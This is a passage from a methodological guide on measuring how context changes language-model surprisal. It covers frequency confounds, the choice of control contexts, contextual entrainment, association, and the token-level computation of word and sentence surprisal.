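The adjusted surprisal is, by construction, uncorrelated with unigram surprisal in the data used to estimate *b*. Context explained much less of the variance in how long people looked at each word when it was measured with adjusted surprisal rather than ordinary surprisal.

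This method attributes everything that surprisal and frequency share to frequency, but it could instead be attributed to surprisal. Opedal and colleagues also tried that, and frequency still explained more of the variance than surprisal in most of the eleven languages.

Another option is to keep surprisal as it is and include unigram surprisal as a separate predictor in a regression. It then makes no difference to the predictions whether the other predictor is surprisal or PMI, because

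β₀ + β₁U + β₂S = β₀ + (β₁ + β₂)U − β₂PMI.

The coefficients of surprisal and PMI have the same size but opposite signs. Only the coefficient of frequency changes in size, so researchers who interpret it have to say whether they fitted the model with surprisal or PMI.

### How frequency can affect a fixed target

The cancellation removes unigram surprisal from the context effect, but the remaining difference in PMI can still depend on frequency, partly because PMI has a higher upper limit for rarer words. Surprisal cannot fall below zero, so a word's PMI cannot exceed its unigram surprisal. Based on wordfreq's figures, a context can raise a word's log probability above its base rate by at most 4.22 bits for *the* and 20.10 bits for *coriander*.

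Rare words also gain more from context in practice. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) reports an experiment that cut off the earlier text at various distances from the word a model had to predict. For words that occurred at least 800 times in the training data, text more than 50 tokens back made almost no difference. Predictions of rarer words benefited from more than 200 tokens of earlier text.

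Word frequency matters when comparing the sizes of context effects, but it doesn't undermine a positive effect for a given target. If a relation lowers the surprisal of nouns by 2 bits and that of pronouns by 0.5 bits, the model may use the relation equally for both, and the difference may arise only because nouns are rarer. A few rare words can also dominate an average over many targets.

Frequency can return through the contexts as well. A model's predictions are closer to overall word frequencies when it is uncertain, as Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, observed in a version of Pythia. They also identified individual neurons that push the predictions towards or away from those frequencies. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, traced this behavior to a single direction in the model's output weights and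 found it in four model families, with sizes up to 405 billion parameters. They write the probability of a token as approximately

P(w | c) ∝ P(w)^λ × L(w, c),

where L is the support that the context gives to the token and λ is the weight on its frequency. At λ = 1 frequency has its full weight, at 0 it has none, and below 0 the model favors rare tokens.

The weight of word frequency depends on how informative the context is. In Wikipedia passages, it fell as the coherent text got longer, stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and rose sharply when they switched to another article partway through. It was also higher after "In this world, we can find the" than after "In the Louvre, we can find the", although the two are about the same length. Matching contexts for length therefore does not ensure that frequency has the same weight in both.

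Taking negative logarithms shows what this does to a comparison:

S(w | c) = λ_c × U(w) − log₂ L(w, c) + log₂ Z_c,

where Z_c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The context effect now includes the term (λ_control − λ_test) × U(w). Suppose that λ is 0.5 after a vague control context and 0.3 after the test context, and that two single-token targets have unigram surprisals of 12 and 18 bits. The term is 2.4 bits for the common target and 3.6 for the rare one. Part of this is offset by the change in Z_c, but that change is the same for both targets. The rare target therefore shows a context effect 1.2 bits larger, even if the test context increases L by the same factor for both.

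A control context made of common, general words is likely to be less informative than a test context made of rare, specific ones. The two contexts should therefore use about equally common words, especially since less expected primes tend to have larger effects. Reusing the same words in both conditions, as Meyer and Schvaneveldt did, achieves this. Shuffling the tokens within a passage makes a poor control, because it keeps the words but removes most of the information they carry together.

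A crossed design with contexts A and B and targets A and B removes much of the problem. Averaging the two context effects cancels the Z terms and leaves a contribution from frequency of

½ × (λ_B − λ_A) × (U_A − U_B),

where U_A and U_B are the unigram surprisals of the two targets. This is zero if the targets are equally common, whatever the difference between the contexts. With unigram surprisals of 12 and 18 bits and weights that differ by 0.2, it is 0.6 bits in one direction or the other, which could easily create or hide a small effect of congruence.

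These formulas are better for finding where frequency enters the comparison than for calculating a correction. The split into frequency and support is approximate, and L may be correlated with frequency across the vocabulary. The weight on frequency is also generally lower in larger models, and in Llama-3.1-70B it becomes negative after enough text. A direct check is to measure the surprisal of words that are unrelated to either context but vary widely in frequency. If the difference in their surprisal between the two contexts grows with their unigram surprisal, frequency has a different weight in each context.

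### When to add a frequency term

Using the same target word in both contexts is enough to show only that a context effect exists, without estimating word frequency, if the contexts are about equally informative. If they are not, the researcher should rewrite them or use a crossed design with equally common targets.

When a regression compares targets that differ in frequency, it should include their unigram surprisal as a predictor, whether the comparison concerns the targets' surprisals or the sizes of their context effects. Subtracting unigram surprisal is not a substitute. The best source of word frequencies is the model's training data, if they are public, or otherwise a large sample of text generated by the model in the language under study. When only an outside word list is available, repeating the analysis with a second list shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of list.

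## Choosing control contexts that rule out repetition, association and position

Keeping the target fixed removes most of the influence of word frequency, but any difference between the two contexts can still produce a context effect. Suppose the target "Maria picked up her violin" is less surprising after "Maria plays in an orchestra" than after some other text. The model may have connected the occupation with Maria, but the effect could also arise because the name *Maria* occurs in both sentences, because *orchestra* and *violin* often occur together, or because the target is no longer at the beginning of the text. A control context rules out one of these alternatives only if it shares the relevant property with the test context.

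### Controls from loosest to strictest

An example test context is "Maria plays in an orchestra and Paul works in a bakery." The table gives invented surprisals for the target "Maria picked up her violin" after this context and after five possible controls.

| Text before the target | Surprisal of the target (bits) | Context effect (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 31.0 | 11.7 |
| A random word: "Promotion." | 31.4 | 12.1 |
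| An unrelated sentence: "The river froze and the ferry stopped running." | 30.2 | 10.9 |
| A different relation: "Maria drives a bus and Paul works in a bakery." | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| The same words rearranged: "Paul plays in an orchestra and Maria works in a bakery." | 20.5 | 1.2 |
| Test context | 19.3 | |

Each control has more in common with the test context than the one above it. Subtracting each row from the one before splits the difference between no context and the test context into parts:

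11.7 = −0.4 + 1.2 + 6.2 + 3.5 + 1.2.

In this example, a random word makes the target slightly more surprising, and a full sentence cancels that increase. Mentioning Maria lowers the target's surprisal by 6.2 bits, and mentioning an orchestra lowers it by another 3.5. Only the last 1.2 bits depend on who plays in the orchestra, so a researcher who used no context as the control would overstate the effect of that information almost tenfold. These amounts would be different if the orchestra were added before Maria.

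With **no context** as the control, the difference includes everything the earlier text contributes. Misra and colleagues used this control only in a second, stricter check, which counted a case as priming only if the target was more probable after the related word than after either the unrelated word or no prime. Far fewer cases passed, and the share fell below half in sentences that strongly favored one word. Measuring the target's probability without a prime shows which of the two contexts changed it.

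Using a **random word** as the control context accounts for the effect of having any text before the target. However, a random word does not match a sentence in length, grammar or topic, and is an odd way to begin a text.

An **unrelated sentence** can match the test context in length and grammar. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) put up to 1,000 tokens of text before pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They counted how often the older models GPT-2 and five sizes of OPT gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Wikipedia sentences barely changed this score at any length, whereas grammatical sentences with the same construction as the pair raised it by up to 20 percentage points, so length cannot explain the rise. But Wikipedia differs from the short, simple test sentences in vocabulary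 and style as well as in construction. A closer control, using sentences from the same collection with other constructions, raised the score only marginally. Sinha and colleagues also tested directly whether shared words could explain the result and found that they could not.

An effect can shrink considerably when the baseline is stricter. Pucci and colleagues hand-annotated a sample of model-written sentences to test whether a prime about giving made its own structure more common. The effect was weaker when the baseline was a prime with neither of the two structures being compared than when it was no prime at all. The differences from the stricter baseline were positive in every model but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

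A control sentence with **a different relation** keeps the person and the grammar and changes only the claim about the person. But a different claim usually needs different words. If *orchestra* occurs only in the test context, its association with *violin* could still explain the surprisal difference.

**Rearranging the same words** also removes that difference, provided they still form a sentence. Scrambled text carries less information, and its bad grammar can itself change the model's predictions. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, ungrammatical context sentences lowered the preference for grammatical test sentences by up to 20 percentage points when the constructions differed. Context sentences with the same construction as the test sentences lowered it by more than 70 points in the largest OPT model. A scrambled control could therefore make an awkward target more probable just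 because both are awkward.

Rearranging the words in a context also changes their distance from the target. In the table, Maria comes first in the test context but second in the control, which puts the name closer to the target. A second pair with the clauses in the opposite order balances this, so that each name comes first once in a test context and once in a control. The second pair's test context is "Paul works in a bakery and Maria plays in an orchestra", and its control is "Maria works in a bakery and Paul plays in an orchestra".

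When the relation concerns form, the control can express the same content without the relation, as in Sinclair and colleagues' control "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". The surprisal difference then reflects the form, plus side effects of the change such as the missing word *for* and a different final noun. This control doesn't work for relations of meaning, because any sentence with the same meaning also has the relation. For the orchestra example, rearranging the words is the strictest option.

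### Repetition

Language models raise the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named this tendency contextual entrainment and measured it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They put a context before a factual question and compared the model's predictions for the next token with and without it. For the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the four types of context were:

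| Type | Context | Token whose probability they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | *white* |
| Irrelevant | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | *Ottawa* |
| Random | "Promotion" | *Promotion* |
| Counterfactual | "On the inside, bananas are green." | *green* |

In every model, the token became more probable after all four types. Without the context, such tokens typically had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The context could make them 10 to 100 times as probable, a context effect of 3.3 to 6.6 bits from a single token. For comparison, the discarded analyses in Ding's experiment shifted the log odds by about 1 bit.

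The random words are the most informative case, because *Promotion* has nothing to do with mangoes. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment does not require a connection in meaning. Meaning does affect its size, since counterfactual statements had a larger effect than true ones. They also distinguish entrainment from sequence copying, in which a model that has seen *A B* predicts *B* when *A* comes up again. Entrainment does not require *A* to recur, but both effects can make a target more predictable when it shares a whole phrase with its context.

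Niu and colleagues then looked for the cause in the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They trained a switch on each head to favor the correct answer over the distracting token while turning off as few heads as possible. This selected 3 to 10% of the heads, depending on the type of fact, and 36 heads for questions about capital cities. With those 36 switched off, the distracting token's average rank among the model's predictions fell from about 38th to about 1,290th, not far from its rank of about 1,757th without any context. The model's performance on other tasks changed little. Different types of fact involved different sets of heads, so switching off these 36 is not a general remedy.

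Yang Liu and Chenhui Chu extended the measurement to whole sentences and 26 models from seven families in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*. For example, they gave models the context "Paris is part of France" and the question "Which country is Tokyo in?", then measured how much the context raised the probability of "Paris is part of France" as the answer. When the contexts were opinions on social and political topics, the average log probability per token of the repeated sentence rose by 3.91 in the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 3.35 in the one with 32 billion. With natural logarithms, this makes each token on average about 50 times as probable in the smaller model and 28 times as probable in the larger one, so entrainment was weaker in the larger model but still strong.

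Liu and Chu also found heads that contribute to entrainment across many types of fact. Switching off these shared heads, 2 to 4% of the total, reduced the average rise from 2.02 to 1.11 across six models. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 2.01, so the reduction did not come from general damage to the model.

Entrainment weakens with model size in some contexts but not in others. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured changes in the logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability.

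| Context | Rise in the repeated token's logit, smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The Pythia models showed the same split. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models copy more readily but are also better at suppressing content that conflicts with what they learned in training, and that a random word creates no such conflict. They inferred this from the models' outputs and did not examine their internals. Both families date from 2023, and the result for counterfactual statements may not hold for newer models, where Liu and Chu found that entrainment grew slightly with size. A researcher therefore can't assume that a large model is free of the problem.

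The simplest remedy is to write a test context and a target that share no content words. The researcher should also check for shared tokens, because two different words may have a token in common. If some overlap is necessary, as with the name *Maria*, the control should contain the same word equally often and at the same distance from the target. The researcher can also let repetition favor the control, as in the piano example. Word-by-word surprisals help too, because an effect that occurs only on repeated words is probably due to repetition. Another test is to replace the test context with a bare list of the words it shares with the target. If the effect stays the same, the relation did not contribute to it.

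Repetition can also hide an effect, because a model's probabilities must add up to 1. Misra and colleagues give the sentence "dana was a young artist who spent many hours a day ___". After the unrelated prime *champagne*, the larger version of BERT gave *painting* a probability of 0.79 and *drawing* 0.06. After the related prime *drawing*, it gave *painting* 0.10 and *drawing* 0.88. The context effect for *painting* is log₂(0.10/0.79), or about −3 bits, but almost all of it comes from the model predicting the prime itself in the blank. *Painting*'s share of the probability left for words other than *drawing* is 84% (0.79/0.94) after *champagne* and 83% (0.10/0.12) after *drawing*. A related prime should therefore not be a plausible replacement for the target.

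### Association

A fixed target can still be more closely associated with one context than with the other, as *violin* is with *orchestra*. Michaelov and colleagues found that, from early in training to the end, a word's similarity in meaning to its context helps predict the probability a model assigns it, even after accounting for the word's frequency and the words before it.

The strength of an association between words depends on how they are related. In Misra and colleagues' tests of BERT, a prime helped the model predict the target word more when the two were synonyms, antonyms or members of the same category, such as *bed* and *sofa*, than when they were related in another way, such as *bow* and *arrow*. The differences were clearest in a sentence that gave almost no other information, "the last word of this sentence is ___".

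Association can raise the probability of a word that makes no sense. Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, used sentences such as "Meg will go to the park to walk her ___ tomorrow". People expect *dog*. Neither *tail* nor *tyre* makes sense there, but *tail* is related to *dog*. The researchers tested eight models, released between 2018 and 2021, on three sets of sentences. The related word was significantly less surprising than the unrelated one in 23 of the 24 combinations, the exception being BERT on one of the sets. People show a similar pattern. The N400, a brain response that is larger for words that are harder to process, is smaller for the related word.

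Michaelov and Bergen kept the context fixed and varied the target, so differences in word frequency may have contributed. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, which tested 35 newer models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. They compared possible events involving an unrelated word, such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest", with impossible events involving a related one, such as the same sentence ending in *medication*. Every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability in about half of the pairs or more. Word frequency affected the results, but relatedness still had a clear effect in a regression that included frequency. Larger Pythia models did no better than smaller ones, and their performance tended to worsen during training. Association therefore still affects newer models.

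Association between words can also look like reasoning about a person. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) introduced the term *semantic leakage* for cases in which a word in the prompt influences a part of the answer it should have no bearing on. For example, a model may complete a text about a man who likes yellow by making him a school bus driver. The model may be inferring a job from the man's tastes, or *yellow* may raise the probability of *school bus* no matter who likes it.

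Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, separated the two explanations by attributing the taste to someone else. They gave nine models prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" and compared the answers with those to "Michael's favorite food is". In all nine models, adding the first sentence made the answers closer in meaning to its topic. This leakage was greater in four of the models when the names differed than when they matched.

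A second experiment measured next-token probabilities in four base models, which have had no training as chat assistants. In some sentences, a person engaged with something stereotypically male or female, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". In others, the person only encountered it, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". Chen and colleagues measured how far each sentence shifted the log odds between words like *She* and *He* towards the stereotype, compared with a generic control. The average shift was 0.81 for shopping and 0.66 for walking past, or 81% as much, so the shopping itself accounts for only about 0.15. With only the generic control, a researcher might have taken the full 0.81 as evidence that the models draw conclusions from where people shop.

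Even that figure is approximate, because the two types of sentence had different controls. The generic sentence for shopping was "Someone shopped at some store", while the one for walking past was "Someone was walking down the street", which mentions no store. Chen and colleagues also found that gender-neutral concepts shifted the predictions slightly towards female words, so the generic sentences were not a perfect match. They reversed the sign for male-associated concepts before averaging, which, like a crossed design, cancels any shift that affects male- and female-associated concepts equally.

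The best control for association contains the associated word but does not state the relation. In the Maria example, this control is the sentence in which Paul plays in the orchestra. If it has the same effect on surprisal as the original sentence, the model's prediction depends on the mention of an orchestra and not on who plays in it.

### Length, distance and topic

A control that is shorter than the test context can be padded to the same length, but some padding is harmful. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced distracting text with whitespace, on the grounds that whitespace carries the least information. Performance still fell as the input grew, regardless of where the relevant information was, and the paper attributes this to length itself.

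Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, challenged this explanation with a task that requires finding one fact in a long text. The context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the measure was the log probability of the right number at the end. Length and the position of the sentence stayed fixed while the surrounding text varied. These are the median losses for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, compared with a context that contained only the sentence:

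| Surrounding text | Loss in log probability (nats) |
|---|---|
| Neutral text, such as random numbers | 0.004 |
| The same text hidden from the model, with its positions still counted | 1.20 |
| Other statements about secret codes | 4.76 |

Neutral text had almost no effect, but hiding it did, probably because this leaves a long gap in the position numbers of a kind that never occurs in training. On multiple-choice questions, 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while whitespace lowered it to 36.0%. Padding should therefore be ordinary visible text. The models in the retrieval task had at most 3 billion parameters, and one of the five, OLMo-2-1B, lost 0.57 nats with only 2,048 tokens of neutral text, so the filler is worth testing on the model under study.

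The harmful statements were mainly those that gave a different code for the same thing. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the average loss was between 0.02 and 0.34 nats without any conflicting statements and between 1.38 and 3.24 nats with at least one. Liu attributes this to competition for attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. These weights add up to 1, so a near copy of the relevant sentence reduces the weight on that sentence. The attention left on the relevant sentence explained 35 to 58% of the variance in the loss, and length explained 2 to 8%, but no experiment changed the attention directly. For the orchestra example, filler that gives Maria a second occupation would be a poor choice.

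Nearby text usually has more influence, so the word that distinguishes the two contexts should also be equally far from the target in both. To study distance itself, a researcher can insert the same neutral sentences between each context and the target, then measure how the context effect changes as more are added. Adding them to only one context would confound distance with the relation being tested.

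A context also indicates the topic and type of text. Without context, Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as *love* and *football*. When Niu and colleagues added "In Russia, the primary language is Russian", *Spanish* became the top answer. The added sentence contains no information about Argentina, but it makes clear that the text is about languages in the literal sense. Any similar sentence about another country might do the same.

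Shared topic and style may affect predictions more in larger models. Liu and Chu measured the effect of an opinion statement on a sentence that neither appeared in the context nor answered the question. The average log probability per token rose by about 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest models of each family and by about 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. They suggest that larger models are better at picking up the topic and style of the context. An unrelated sentence is therefore a particularly weak control for a large model, and the control should match the test context in topic and kind of text. A second target on the same topic, but without the relation being tested, can show whether topic explains the effect. If its log probability rises as much as the first target's, the effect comes from the topic.

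### Implausible contexts

A control context should be as plausible as the test context, rather than a false version of it. False statements caused more entrainment than true ones in experiments by Niu and colleagues, and less expected primes tend to have larger effects. A control such as "Maria plays in a bakery" may therefore change the target's surprisal because it is odd, regardless of Maria's occupation. Two equally ordinary statements, such as "Ali turns left" and "Ali turns right", avoid this problem.

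Computing the surprisal of the contexts themselves shows whether they are equally plausible to the model. If one is consistently more surprising, the researcher can rewrite it or select pairs with similar surprisal. A crossed design also cancels the effect of an odd context, as long as that effect is the same for both targets.

The table lists the confounds with the sign that gives each away and the control that removes it.

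| Confound | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Any earlier text | The effect disappears when an unrelated sentence replaces the empty context | A sentence of the same length and grammar |
| Repetition | The effect occurs mainly on words from the context, or a bare list of those words produces it | No shared tokens, or the same shared tokens at the same distance in both contexts |
| A prime that could replace the target | The effect is negative and the prime itself becomes the top prediction | A prime that does not fit in the target's place |
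| Association | The effect remains when the statement is about someone else | The same words rearranged, or the associated word in a sentence without the relation |
| Topic or type of text | Other targets on the same topic gain as much | A control on the same topic and in the same style |
| Length | The effect changes when one context gets neutral padding | Equal length, with ordinary visible text as padding |
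| Distance or order | The effect changes when two clauses swap places | Equal distance to the target, and both orders |
| Conflicting statements | The effect shrinks when the filler says something else about the same subject | Filler about other subjects |
| Implausible context | One context has a much higher surprisal than the other | Equally plausible contexts, or a crossed design |

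## Computing surprisal for words, sentences and parts of sentences

Once researchers have the contexts and the target, they can compute a context effect by running the model once per context. Most mistakes at this stage happen because the model's tokens often don't match the words or phrases researchers want to measure.

### From joined text to a context effect

A researcher first joins each context to the target with the same separator. Sinha and colleagues used a period and a single space. Most tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, include the space before a word in that word's first token. If a researcher tokenizes the context separately and leaves a space at its end, the model receives a lone space followed by *She* without one, a sequence that rarely if ever appears in its training data. It is safer to tokenize the joined text as a whole, then check that the target consists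 of the same tokens after both contexts. The same problem arises in tests where a model continues a prompt. *TokEval* (2026) handles it by deleting the affected tokens at the end of the prompt and having the model regenerate their text.

The researcher then runs the model on each joined text. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token, so the probability of the target's first token is in the output for the last token of the context. Reading it from the next position gives a meaningless value. Most software returns log probabilities in nats, which the researcher converts to bits.

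Here are invented values for the violin example, with *violin* split into two tokens:

| Token | Log probability after "Maria works in a bakery." (nats) | Log probability after "Maria plays in an orchestra." (nats) | Context effect (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | −1.39 | −1.46 | −0.1 |
| picked | −4.30 | −4.02 | 0.4 |
| up | −0.42 | −0.42 | 0.0 |
| her | −1.66 | −1.52 | 0.2 |
| viol | −6.45 | −3.40 | 4.4 |
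| in | −0.14 | −0.07 | 0.1 |
| Total | −14.36 | −10.89 | 5.0 |

The effects on the last two tokens add up to the 4.5 bits for *violin*.

### Words made of several tokens

A word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) uses this definition for Chinese. The sum gives each word its own value only if no token contains parts of two words, an assumption that *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) states. Most tokenizers meet this condition, but *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) mentions one with an option to create tokens that span several words.

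Averaging surprisal over a word's tokens is a mistake, because the later tokens are usually easy to predict from the first. Suppose *salt* is one token with a surprisal of 8 bits and *coriander* is three tokens with 12, 0.6 and 0.3 bits. *Coriander* has a total surprisal of 12.9 bits, but its average of 4.3 bits makes it look more predictable than *salt*. *Ask a Local* (2025) avoids this bias by taking the highest token surprisal in each word. Summing also avoids it, and the sum, unlike the maximum, corresponds to the probability of the whole word.

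Even the sum of a string's token surprisals depends on the tokenizer. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimates that having a single token for a string raises the string's log probability by 2.88 nats, which makes it about 18 times as probable. This bias did not shrink during training, even in the largest models tested (850 million parameters). A difference in surprisal between two words can therefore reflect how the tokenizer divides them. When the same target is compared in two contexts, it is divided the same way in both, so most of the bias should cancel.

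### The space before a word

Because the space belongs to the start of the next word, a model's tokens don't show where the current word ends. After "She saw the", the token *mark* could be the whole word or the beginning of *marker* or *marking*. Its probability covers all of these. Pimentel and Meister discovered this problem at the same time as Oh and Schuler (2024), who describe it in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*. Both pairs of researchers propose the same correction:

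P(w | c) = P(tokens of w | c) × B(c w) / B(c),

where B is the total probability of all tokens that can begin a new word, or end the text, at that point. Suppose that the token *mark* has a probability of 0.02, that a new word is certain to begin before it, and that one begins after it with a probability of 0.25. The probability of the word *mark* is then 0.005, and its surprisal rises from 5.6 to 7.6 bits.

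Without the correction, when a word ends unexpectedly, the surprisal of its ending there counts towards the next word. Oh and Schuler give the example "I was a mat in France", which is stranger than "I was a matron in France". GPT-2 XL builds *matron* from *mat* and *ron*, so the usual calculation can never make *matron* more probable than *mat*. The model gives *ron* a high probability after *mat*, so part of the surprisal that belongs to *mat* is counted on *in* instead.

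The correction matters much less for a whole target than for one of its words. If b_t is the surprisal of a word boundary after word t, the corrected surprisal of that word is

S(w_t) + b_t − b_{t−1}.

When we add up the surprisals of the n words in a target, each boundary term inside the target is added once and subtracted once, leaving only b_n − b_0, the term for the boundary after the last word minus the one for the boundary before the first. Nothing cancels for a single word. Oh and Schuler studied sentences in which a missing comma makes *the room* look like the object of *left* until the next word, *turned*, rules this out. GPT-2 assigned a high probability to a comma after *room*, and the usual calculation included the surprisal from its absence in the surprisal of *turned*. The correction moved that surprisal to *room*, which reduced the slowdown that the model predicted for readers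 on the two words after *turned*.

The correction has had small and inconsistent effects in ordinary reading data. Pimentel and Meister found that it slightly improved predictions of reading times, while Oh and Schuler found that it made them worse. Oh and Schuler suspect that the results differ because the regressions did. The correction needs no extra run of the model, so there is little reason to omit it when measuring a single word's surprisal.

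### Choosing a unit other than the token

Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues argue in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) that the 2024 corrections still let the tokenizer decide what counts as a word. The formal scheme behind the corrections treats a name at the beginning of a text and the same name after a space as two different words. It also requires a fixed list of symbols that mark boundaries, but a comma is part of the word in "1,000" and separates words in "end, he said". Kiegeland and colleagues recommend choosing the unit first, then converting the model's probabilities into probabilities for that unit.

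In *Transducing Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this without retraining the model. They combine the model with a finite-state transducer, a simple machine that rewrites one string as another, and add up the probabilities of all token sequences that the transducer turns into the same string. For example, they find the probability of *hello* regardless of capitalization by adding up GPT-2's probabilities for *hello*, *Hello*, *HELLO* and every other variant, including every way to build each one from tokens. A transducer for words can treat a comma as a separate unit or not, depending on the following character.

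The number of token sequences can be very large or infinite, so the original algorithm discards improbable ones. This makes the estimated probability of a text too low by an unknown amount. In *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) instead choose at random which sequences to keep and give those more weight, so the estimate is correct on average. When they recomputed surprisal for the texts that Kiegeland and colleagues had used, total surprisal fell by 106 nats, but the conclusions about reading times did not change.

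The choice of unit affected some of those conclusions. In tests with the smallest GPT-2, surprisal helped predict total reading time for tokens and words but not for single characters. For the duration of the first look, the result for words separated by spaces depended on whether each space was counted as part of the word before it or the word after it.

A transducer is necessary when the part of interest begins or ends inside a token. For example, GPT-2 splits *Predictive* after the *P*, so its token probabilities alone don't give the surprisal of *Pre*. Comparing one fixed target in two contexts usually doesn't require a transducer.

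### A target with nothing before it

Left-to-right models predict each token from earlier ones, so they assign no probability to the first token of a text unless something precedes it. If a program leaves this token out of the summed surprisal, the total for a target without context is too low. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, solved this for GPT-2 by putting the model's start token before the text and leaving the start token out of the score. *TokEval* does the same because a start token preceded every document in training.

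Other models may not have been trained with a start token. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that open models follow no consistent practice, and that training with or without a start token made little difference to performance. The researcher therefore has to look up each model's convention, use it in every condition, and check that the software doesn't add the token twice. If the model has no start token, the researcher should leave the first word out of the total in every condition.

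A target with no context also begins with a different token, because its first word has no space before it. Pimentel and Meister give a separate correction for this case. Using a neutral sentence as the control context avoids both problems.

### Totals and means

When targets vary in length, a total and a mean can put them in different orders. These surprisals are invented:

| | "Maria tuned her violin" (4 words) | "Maria picked up her violin and walked to the stage" (10 words) |
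|---|---|---|
| After the control context (bits) | 28.0 | 50.0 |
| After the test context (bits) | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| After the test context, per word | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Context effect (bits) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Context effect per word | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The longer sentence has a higher total surprisal and a larger total context effect, but both are smaller per word than in the shorter sentence. Within one item, the context effect has the same sign whether we use totals or per-word averages, because averaging divides both surprisals by the same number.

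The total measures how much more probable the context makes the whole target, which is 16 times for the short sentence and 32 times for the long one. If the context affects only *violin*, adding words lowers the mean without changing the total. If it affects every word a little, as a shift in style might, the total grows with length and the mean stays about the same. The best solution is to write targets of equal length. Otherwise, the researcher can measure the same short region in every target or report both scores.

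Length matters more when comparing sentences, since longer sentences tend to have lower total log probabilities. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) describes a compromise that divides the log probability by ((5 + n)/6)^α, where n is the number of tokens. Setting α to 0 gives the total, and higher values correct more strongly for length. When Hu and colleagues pooled sentences of different kinds, the mean log probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences somewhat better than the total. However, *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) points out that dividing by the number of tokens makes scores depend on the tokenizer. Dividing by the number of words is better for comparing models with different tokenizers.

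### Masked models, chat models and hidden probabilities

Masked models such as BERT don't provide the left-to-right probabilities that the calculation above needs. The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) popularized. The researcher masks each token in turn, takes the log probability of the correct token given all the others, and sums these log probabilities. The sum is not the log probability of the sentence, because each prediction also uses later words. When comparing contexts, those later words may already provide the information that the earlier context would have added, which can hide the context's effect.

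Kauf and Ivanova found that this score is far too high for words of several tokens. BERT divides *souvenir* into *so*, *uven* and *ir*, and each piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible. In their test sentences, longer sentences were even less surprising on average. They fixed this by hiding the later pieces of a word along with the piece being predicted. This restored the expected relationship between length and surprisal, and raised accuracy on a large set of grammatical contrasts by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points in four models. *AmchiBias* (2026) uses the corrected score. The original score is adequate if the word of interest is a single token, as in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026), which measures the surprisal of *may* and *must*.

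Developers train chat models on conversations in a format called a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Plain text lacks these markers, so it differs from these conversations. A researcher who adds the markers has to decide whose turn contains the target, and the markers may separate the target from the context. A base model is the simpler choice for questions about text prediction. If the question is about the chat model itself, the format must be identical in both conditions, and repeating the test in a second format shows whether the result depends on the format.

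There is little evidence on how much chat training changes context effects. In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. They found no strong overall pattern, but the effect for a particular pair of sentences often differed considerably between the two versions. They consider their sample too small to generalize from. A result from a base model therefore may not hold for the chat model built on it.

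Some commercial interfaces return only text, or give log probabilities only for tokens the model generates, so researchers can't use them to score a fixed sentence. If the interface lists the most probable next tokens, researchers may still be able to measure a one-token target, but if the target is missing from the list, they get only an upper limit on its probability. Sampling works for common continuations, but most sentences appear too rarely. The violin sentence, for example, would appear about once in 53,000 attempts. In practice, researchers can instead use an open model or count a broader category in generated text, such as all passive sentences.

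### Where in the target to measure

A sentence's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, so a researcher can see which words produce a context effect. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of prompts and checks whether the words that ought to matter account for the difference between them. Sometimes it is enough to measure a single word. Başar and colleagues placed the same clause after a context that suggested an obligation and after one that suggested an inference, and measured the surprisal of only *may* or *must*.

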